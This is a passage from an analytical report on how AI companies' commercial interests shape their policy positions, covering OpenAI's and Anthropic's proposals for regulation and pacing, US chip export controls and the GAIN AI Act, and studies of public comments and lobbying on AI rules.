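Through most of this record, OpenAI wants a national authority to judge the models and the states to do less. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls the plan "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass matching laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and these would become a national standard. Federal experts would test the models, because they have technical resources and access to classified information that states lack.

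Lehane's argument about expertise is sound, but it was also convenient. The federal testing system did not yet exist in July 2026, so a lab that opposed state evaluations in favour of federal ones would avoid both for the time being. Lehane also warns that varied state laws divert resources at start-ups and small companies. The Massachusetts texts put their heaviest duties on large developers, so this concern applies mostly to companies like OpenAI.

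The commercial motive is most obvious for the liability bill, which would have removed a potentially ruinous cost. The change over SB 53 is harder to interpret. The Hugging Face attack both gave OpenAI new evidence of danger and damaged its reputation, and either could have changed its mind. In September it endorsed four more California safety bills while seeking national rules that would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls this a regulatory moat, but the exemption for open models would spare the competitors that undercut OpenAI's prices most.

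On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

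Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could then stay under the limit while its models became much better at hacking or research. The choice of measure would also affect which labs have to slow down, because a lab that relies more on reinforcement learning could improve its models further before reaching the limit. Both companies therefore have a commercial stake in which measure is chosen, but outsiders can check Kaplan's claim by comparing the abilities of models with equal perplexity. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, which a company that only wanted to block the plan would have had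 little reason to do.

### Requests to slow down

A limit that all the labs observe could improve safety, but it could also work like a cartel. Developers spend enormous sums to replace models that are still selling. If they slowed down together, each could sell its current model for longer and spend less on the next one. The gain would disappear if developers outside the agreement, such as Moonshot, used the time to catch up.

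On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Axios reported that Anthropic itself joined them. The employees' agreement is less persuasive because their labs, though rivals, share an interest on this question. An endorsement from a chipmaker, which would lose sales in a slowdown, would count for more. Still, the employees know the technology, and some presumably risked their employers' displeasure by signing.

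On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule, even if they would profit from it, but forbids them to agree privately to restrict what they sell. Executives' public statements in favour of a slowdown fall somewhere between the two. Several executives could say the same thing because they share a belief, or because each is signalling that their company will hold back if the others do.

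Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would remove an obstacle to cooperation, but also a protection for customers. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had asked Congress for similar guidance in June.

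## Positions on chips and export controls

Of the three measures Amodei requested in July 2026, tighter limits on chip sales to China would cost NVIDIA the most. He requested them even though NVIDIA supplies Anthropic and has agreed to invest in it. The sharpest split over chips came in late 2025, when firms that buy AI chips and NVIDIA, which sells most of them, took opposite sides on a bill, and both sides argued that their position served the national interest.

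### What the controls restrict

American companies may sell AI chips to most of the world, but sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to ship the more powerful ones to certain countries. BIS imposed these limits in October 2022, citing China's military use of AI, and widened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

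People who want governments to control AI often start with compute because it is the easiest ingredient to control. Code and data are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes this case. BIS argues more narrowly in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that models trained on these chips could help a hostile government design weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. Export controls limit who has powerful AI, but they don't make any model safer, and an American lab with all the chips it wants can still release a dangerous one.

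NVIDIA's prospects in China have changed twice in a year. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind NVIDIA's best at the time. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application individually, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An American laboratory has to test the chips first, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country, which would earn the US government money from sales it used to forbid.

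In November 2026, however, BIS tightened its controls. Chinese companies that could not import chips had been able to rent them in data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

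Huang had resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive the week before. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) links his departure partly to reports of a relationship with a businesswoman at Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for NVIDIA chips, some of which may have gone to China. He was back in the job by 4 December.

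Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers and goods that pass lawfully through other countries account for some of the gap. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach. The firm behind the estimate, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip shipments, so it gains from attention to the subject, though not obviously from any particular answer.

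### The security arguments and the sales behind them

Huang argues that selling chips abroad keeps the world using American technology, because developers write software for the chips they have. In his view, if Chinese developers can't buy NVIDIA's chips, they will buy Huawei's, and their money and software will help Huawei compete everywhere else. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The national loss he describes is also a loss of customers for NVIDIA, so his policy argument closely matches the company's commercial interest.

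Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that access to chips determines who leads in AI. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that the most powerful models would need millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. Anthropic would also profit from these controls. They raise rivals' costs, much as limits on distillation do, and a rival short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, takes fewer of Anthropic's customers.

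Each chip sold to China adds to its computing power now and may deprive Huawei of a customer later. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon AI becomes decisive. Amodei's argument is stronger if that takes three years, and Huang's may be stronger if it takes twenty. Officials can't verify either forecast, but they can estimate how many chips Huawei is able to make. If factories and equipment limit its output, Huawei will sell every chip it makes whatever NVIDIA does, and American chips will add to China's total. If a lack of customers limits its output, American sales could hold Huawei back. Neither Anthropic nor NVIDIA is a neutral source, so the estimate should come from someone else.

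Cloud companies buy the same chips that foreign customers want, and they also want to install them abroad. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the government to drop its limits on the number of chips a middle tier of countries could receive. He wanted exports to go to data centres run by "trusted providers" that met physical security and cybersecurity standards, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm. The limits came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration never enforced. In July, Smith presented Microsoft's partnership with an AI company in the United Arab Emirates as a model for other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With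 UAE* (2025). Microsoft sells the use of guarded data centres, which also improve security because chips are harder to smuggle out of them.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their September text is in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). In November they and four colleagues introduced a rewritten version as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

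| Clause | September text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | Advanced chips to any country outside a list of partners | Data-centre chips to buyers based in China or other countries of concern, or with parent companies there |
| American priority | 15 business days to match the foreign buyer's terms | 15 business days to ask to buy, and 15 more to take real steps towards buying |
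| Proof that Americans don't go short | No backlog of American orders, now or foreseeable | Same, judged by normal delivery times and over the next 12 months |
| Prices | No better terms for foreign buyers | Same |
| Chips made only for a company's internal use | No exemption | Exempt from the priority rules |
| American-owned data centres abroad | No exemption | "Trusted" American owners need fewer licences outside countries of concern |

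Two of the changes suited the cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design chips for their own data centres, and the exemption for internal use might have covered those chips, depending on whether renting them out counts as internal use. The clause on trusted owners closely resembled what Smith had asked for in May. To qualify, a company would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass yearly checks and have no more than 10% of its ownership in countries of concern. A large American cloud company could meet those terms far more easily than a start-up or a foreign competitor.

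A week after the November text appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the Act. Reuters, whose summary appears in Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, could not verify the report. Microsoft had supported the Act publicly, while officials of Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Anthropic was also in favour, and Google and Meta took no position. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), the Act's three corporate backers liked its exemption for trusted companies. They may therefore support the Act more for its effect on their own exports than for its limits on exports to China.

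NVIDIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the Act, although the association had earlier called export controls "an important tool for safeguarding national security" in its comments on the diffusion rule (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). NVIDIA told lawmakers that the Act would restrict competition worldwide and that American buyers faced no shortage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the Act, responded by quoting Huang's statement to investors that "everything's sold out."

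Both of NVIDIA's statements could be true. A company can sell every chip it makes and still deliver each order on the agreed date, and the November text would not count that as a backlog. But the senators had noticed that the statements were made to different audiences, and their new version required a chipmaker certifying that exports would cause no shortage to take account of what it had told investors. This was sensible, because securities law penalizes companies for misleading investors, and a company that played down demand to Congress would have to do the same to shareholders.

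Some opponents of the GAIN AI Act did not sell chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the Act would cover even older chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier controls, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the Act could defeat its own purpose. Both think tanks accept corporate donations, so they are not perfectly disinterested, but their objections show that one could oppose the Act without a stake in NVIDIA's sales.

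The Senate passed the defence bill, including the Act, on 9 October 2025. The House version never contained the Act, and negotiators left it out in December, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major lobbying win for NVIDIA and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December, and the H200 announcement came five days later.

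The White House had opposed the Act since at least September, when David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it, so that sequence is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration thought the Act would undermine a strategy of spreading American technology around the world. NVIDIA may have shaped that strategy or merely benefited from it. As of June 2026, the separate bill was still in committee, with no recorded action since its introduction.

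The January 2026 rule gives American customers priority, as the Act would have. A company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify that the exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. It may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American users. The rule lets NVIDIA apply to make these sales and gives the cloud companies some protection for their deliveries. It does not include the Act's exemption for trusted companies, though the November rule exempts American-headquartered buyers from the new licence requirements in five countries.

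### Why buyers and sellers disagreed

In a hypothetical example of the commercial stakes, a chipmaker has 100 chips to sell this year. At a price of 20, American buyers want 100 chips and Chinese buyers want 40. At a price of 30, American buyers want 80 and Chinese buyers want 20. If the chipmaker keeps the price at 20 to keep customers loyal, it can't fill every order, so it divides the chips in proportion to order size.

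| | Chips to American buyers | Chips to Chinese buyers | Chipmaker's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 20, no priority | 71 | 29 | 2,000 |
| Price of 20, American priority | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Price of 30, with or without priority | 80 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Exports banned, price falls to 20 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

The right to buy first matters only when the price is too low to clear the market. In that case American buyers gain 29 chips, and the chipmaker loses no revenue this year because it still sells everything. At a price of 30, every American willing to pay already has a chip, so priority is worth nothing. If NVIDIA was right that there was no shortage, a rule that worked as written would barely have affected its exports, and if there was a shortage, NVIDIA would have lost few immediate sales.

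NVIDIA's opposition makes more sense in the long run. Once factories catch up with demand, a chipmaker will want its Chinese customers back, but by then they may have rebuilt their software around Huawei's chips. The Act would also have added public notices, waiting periods and penalties to every Chinese sale, and a large American customer could have used its right to buy first as a bargaining tool. The cloud companies would have benefited immediately, because they would have received more chips while Chinese cloud companies received fewer.

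Buyers and sellers therefore had reasons to notice different dangers. A cloud company waiting for chips can easily see the harm in sending them to China, while a chipmaker can easily see the harm in losing a market, so neither had to invent its argument. An official would learn more by asking Microsoft what it thinks will happen to Huawei, and NVIDIA what it thinks Chinese laboratories will do with the H200s, because those are the dangers each company left out.

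### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad. By July 2026, a House committee had advanced a version of it, and Senate leaders planned to include it in that year's defence bill despite significant opposition from the technology industry, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office.

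NVIDIA objected to built-in controls in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments could also use any hidden way to access or disable a chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found flaws. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object publicly. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained such controls, and it could lose sales if customers suspected that they did.

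Most security engineers would agree with Reber about a kill switch, since anyone who stole the means to trigger it could shut down hospitals or banks. A location check can be much simpler. Brass and Aarne describe one in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 37 milliseconds to answer a server there by fibre.

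This check gives nobody the power to switch the chip off or read its data, so Reber's main argument doesn't apply to it. But a smuggler who extracted the secret key could answer the check from another location, and slow networks would make some honest owners fail. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia used by a customer in Beijing would pass, a gap BIS tried to close in November.

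In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays, which customers could choose to install. This is evidence against the idea that location checks are impractical. Smugglers wouldn't use an optional tool, but its existence narrows the dispute to whether the government should make location checks compulsory, a question on which NVIDIA's engineers have no special authority.

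### Where interest fails to predict position

Google and Meta buy enormous numbers of chips, so the example above suggests that they would have supported the GAIN AI Act. They may have stayed neutral because they also had an interest in not offending NVIDIA, which they depend on for scarce chips. The same interest would also explain why Amazon reportedly gave its support in private. Microsoft's public endorsement is a little more informative than Amazon's private one, because NVIDIA could punish only supporters it knew about.

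OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same kind of product and would both gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Yet at the May 2025 hearing Sam Altman took a position close to NVIDIA's, saying that America should aim to win the spread of AI technology, with some safeguards, instead of stopping it. OpenAI was then planning a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates and needed permission to send chips there, so this position was also consistent with its commercial interests. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor, told the senators that export controls were necessary but wanted the diffusion rule repealed. Like the trade association, she accepted controls in general but opposed the one under discussion.

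Anthropic has publicly criticized chip sales to China, although its dependence on its suppliers gives it a reason to stay silent. In November 2025 NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on NVIDIA's chips. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that cared only about good relations with an investor would not have made that comparison. The risk to Anthropic was limited, however, because it also trains its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. NVIDIA could not easily have cut it off, and would have lost a very large customer by trying.

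This outspokenness shows that Anthropic will annoy a supplier over chip policy. It doesn't show whether Anthropic is acting from belief or commercial interest, because tighter controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Backing a rule at the expense of its own sales would be better evidence of a company's belief, but none of the GAIN AI Act's known corporate supporters did so. Anthropic came closest in September 2025, when it stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when the company was earning about $5 billion a year. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil its models. Still, no law required the ban, and Anthropic accepted a certain loss of revenue for a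 benefit it might not receive.

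## Studies of comments and lobbying on AI policy

The disputes over open weights, distillation and chips mostly involved well-known companies. Researchers have also studied comments from hundreds of less prominent organisations and lobbying out of public view. This research can show whether the link between a company's business and its requests holds more widely, and some studies test whether officials act on what companies tell them.

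### Who answers a request for comments

A US agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before it finalizes the rule. Agencies can also invite comments before they have a proposal. The White House did this in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 submissions, including one from the Frontier Model Forum.

For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the public comments. About 93% came from individuals, and around 95% of those concerned copyright. Organisations sent 721 submissions, from which IFP extracted most of its 4,784 policy recommendations. IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, such as power lines and data centres, but only 194 on export controls and 156 on open-source AI. Developers of frontier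 models tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid discussing evidence about risks.

Such counts are a poor guide to public opinion. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government requests for comment on AI in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents depended on how each government designed and publicised its request. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms about 24%. Companies may dominate the replies to a request because the agency advertised it where their lobbyists would see it.

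In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used the Action Plan submissions to examine whether the technology industry is united on AI policy. They read 45 submissions closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash label the whole set. The model classified each author as a large technology company, a smaller one or civil society, and assigned up to two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist", "open AI innovator" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on the type of author about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, although two models can misread a comment in the same way.

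The companies agreed that America should lead in AI, that regulation should be light and that federal law should override state laws. Large companies wanted one set of rules for their national operations, while venture capital firms wanted to keep compliance costs low for start-ups. Advocacy groups were more willing to let states experiment. A single national rule would save nearly all the companies money, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is good policy, as in Krishna and Morgan's model of experts who share a bias.

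Companies disagreed about openness, export controls and mandatory testing. Carvão and colleagues conclude that positions varied with business model, size and perceived strategic advantage. For example, Meta and IBM argued for open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights. Sellers of business software such as IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust and documentation, mostly through voluntary standards. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly.

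This broadly supports the first section's predictions from revenue, but the labels are so loose that a match is easy to find. Intel appears among both the "responsible AI advocates" and the "safety advocates". Carvão and colleagues write that Amazon saw openness as a vulnerability, but the quotation they cite is about cyber defence and doesn't mention open models. Amazon signed the open-weights letter a year later. A bigger problem is that the civil society group they compare with industry contains trade associations, JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and more than 9,000 individuals, so its totals mostly reflect complaints about copyright. Carvão discloses that he is a former IBM executive and a venture investor.

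### The evidence that commenters cite

Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by submitting so much technical material that no one else can match or check it. If this were happening through public comments on AI, companies' comments should contain an unusual amount of evidence.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments in 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers chose dockets that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers dropped attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and supplementary files.

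The researchers first marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash separate instructions for extracting hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and compared its output with their own markings. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those they had marked, depending on the type. They sorted the results into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules where possible and Claude Opus 5 or manual coding for the rest.

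Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare comments of equal length. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected citations) = 1.39 + effect of commenter type + 1.26 × (log of word count − its average)

It also allows for some organisations citing more than others of their type, and for some dockets attracting more citations than others. The estimates below are relative to businesses, the largest group, with 709 comments. The last column follows from the formula.

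| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade or coalition group | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

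The differences among the last four groups are too small to distinguish from chance. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so length matters roughly as much as whether the author is a university or a business.

Holding length constant could hide information capture, which works through volume. A company that wanted to overwhelm a regulator could write a longer comment, and the regression would adjust for the extra length. For research articles, however, the raw totals point in the same direction as the regression. Businesses cited 748 research works, universities 1,146 and civil society groups 1,302, although businesses sent more comments than either.

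Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes everything from news articles to a company's own blog. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade and coalition groups, the category closest to the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, but there was no clear difference in how often the two cited research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms make informal arguments and their associations make legal ones. Legal citations help an agency write a rule that will survive in court, but they provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

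Based on earlier work on food companies, the researchers expected businesses to cite their own material more than other groups did. About half of the businesses' comments did so, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations made 55% of the self-citations: thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade or coalition groups.

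When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. The figure was 49% for civil society groups and 38% for universities. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, and commenters of every type cited them at similar rates overall, so the higher share for businesses may partly reflect how company laboratories publish. The sample is also small. The stated margin of error, 55% to 72%, treats the 117 citations as independent, but a few laboratories that often cite themselves could account for many of them. Tran and colleagues found that 16% of the research businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities, which does not support the paper's statement that businesses most often refer to their own research.

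Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, because businesses supplied neither more technical material nor more formal research than other commenters. A company can still persuade an agency by describing its own costs or engineering experience without citing anything, though such claims are harder for an official to check. Tran and colleagues also note that the thin evidence in companies' comments conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

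Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment requested, how it used its citations or whether the citations influenced anyone. This makes their labels for the commenters less convincing. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning advisers who widen an official's choices, because these groups cited many kinds of source, but a group could cite 50 varied sources that all support the ban it wants. The study also covered only public comments, and Tran and colleagues believe the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

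### Lobbying, money and safety arguments

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from legislatures, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none came from companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

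| Route of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by defining which harms count | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

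The last row fits the later finding about comments. These experts thought that companies gained more from choosing the questions and withholding information than from flooding agencies with it. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than their opponents. Some interviewees also described large companies steering their trade associations. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private, which is a reason to compare a coalition's published statements with records of its meetings.

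Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but most did not think industry had already captured US policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. One of the three said AI developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their models into a successful business. That reason no longer applies, so the interviews are better evidence of how influence worked in 2024 than of what the labs want now.

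Wei and colleagues cite a study which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Such figures show who can pay for the most frequent access to officials. They also help an official estimate how much a company expects to gain from a decision, but not whether its argument is sound, since companies hire lobbyists just as readily when their arguments are bad.

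Campaign money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A politician who feared a well-funded opponent might then drop a bill even if no one donated, and a study of donations would miss this effect.

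More recent critics use the word "capture" less cautiously. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. Their charge of capture would still have to pass Carpenter's test for each decision.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can become an argument against regulation. They say developers of closed models present safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, but too immature to support binding law. Governments and companies then pay for more research into testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and gives lawmakers a reason to wait. In 2024, for example, Dario Amodei wrote of a California bill that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not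 to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

These two views of testing can be consistent. A test may be good enough to guide a developer that can revise it next month, but too unreliable to write into a statute that takes years to amend. An official could ask the company how good the tests would have to become before it supported a law, and hold it to the answer. Anthropic eventually stopped arguing for waiting and called for mandatory testing.

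Companies that favour open models have also cited the public benefits of their work when seeking exemptions. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems or banned practices. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted similar exceptions in the California bill. Yew and Judge point out that such exemptions are worth more to a company that can influence the definition of "open source". Meta called its Llama models open source, although critics disputed this.

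Yew and Judge don't argue that tests or open releases fail to protect people. They chose their examples to illustrate a mechanism, so the examples can't show how often companies use safety work in this way or whether they intend to. Lawmakers can still treat "this technique improves safety" and "this technique makes a law unnecessary" as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

### Whether officials change rules in response

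Research on rulemaking outside AI has produced mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others used more data and found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

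An agency may also discuss a comment without following it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because they want a record they can defend in court, and large companies are more likely to sue. An agency may therefore cite a coalition often even if the coalition had very little effect on the rule.

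In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used software and a language model to extract individual obligations, the separate duties that a rule imposes, from draft and final rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They matched these obligations with 786,197 comments and checked which obligations the agency had revised. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that comments are the main force behind changes to a rule. Industry could still have influenced these revisions, for example by asking for them in meetings, but the agency's own staff, its lawyers or the White House could equally have prompted them.

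There is less evidence on the size and breadth of coalitions. A study by Steven Balla and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that mass campaigns of near-identical comments have little measurable effect on final rules. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Together these findings suggest that adding signatories to a comment matters less than adding information. But one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, from a technical research organisation, said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to it.

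If that expert is right, officials may be swayed when companies that would all gain from a rule agree on it, even though such agreement is weak evidence according to the models of advice. None of these studies compares a coalition of natural opponents with an equally large coalition whose members share an interest, so they can't show whether officials tell the two apart. An official can do so by asking which members would lose money if she granted the coalition's request.

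### What a match between business and position can establish

When most companies of one type make the same request, an official can expect the next one to lean the same way. She can also notice exceptions, such as a cloud company that asks for limits on open models, and find out why. The comments on the Action Plan are good enough for this purpose, although the close reading covered only 16 large technology companies and did not include NVIDIA.

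The same pattern is much weaker evidence of what the companies believe, because companies choose whether to comment. Suppose that 100 companies rent out compute, and that 60 of them think open weights help security while 40 think the opposite. Supporting open weights publicly pleases their customers, so half of the 60 send a comment. Opposing them is bad for business, so only one in twenty of the 40 does. The official receives 30 comments in favour and two against, and sees 94% support when the true figure is 60%. Every commenter was sincere, and commercial interest affected the result only by keeping some companies quiet.

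A researcher could reduce this problem by following the same company across several dockets, including some where it has nothing to gain. If the company argued for openness only where openness increased its revenue, revenue would explain its position better than belief. Tran and colleagues' collection contains many organisations that commented more than once, but someone would first have to record what each comment requested.

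Even if a company's business perfectly predicted its position, an official could not tell from that whether its claims were true. Studies of comments measure how often companies make a claim but not whether it was correct, so researchers cannot use them alone to estimate a likelihood ratio. For that, they need past claims that events or tests have since shown to be true or false.

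## Court cases and disputes in technical standards bodies

For more than a century, engineers' associations have ruled on which products are safe, and companies that lost sales over a ruling have sometimes sued. Lawsuits are unusually good evidence of motive because a court can order both sides to hand over letters, invoices and memos, and can make witnesses answer under oath. Most of these papers were written to colleagues before the lawsuit, when the writers had little reason to disguise what they wanted. By contrast, when a company submits comments to an agency, its lawyers have usually reviewed them first.

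Court records are weaker evidence of whether a safety claim was true. Lawyers choose which documents a jury sees, and a judge can often decide whether a company broke the law without deciding whether its competitor's product was dangerous.

### A letter about boiler safety

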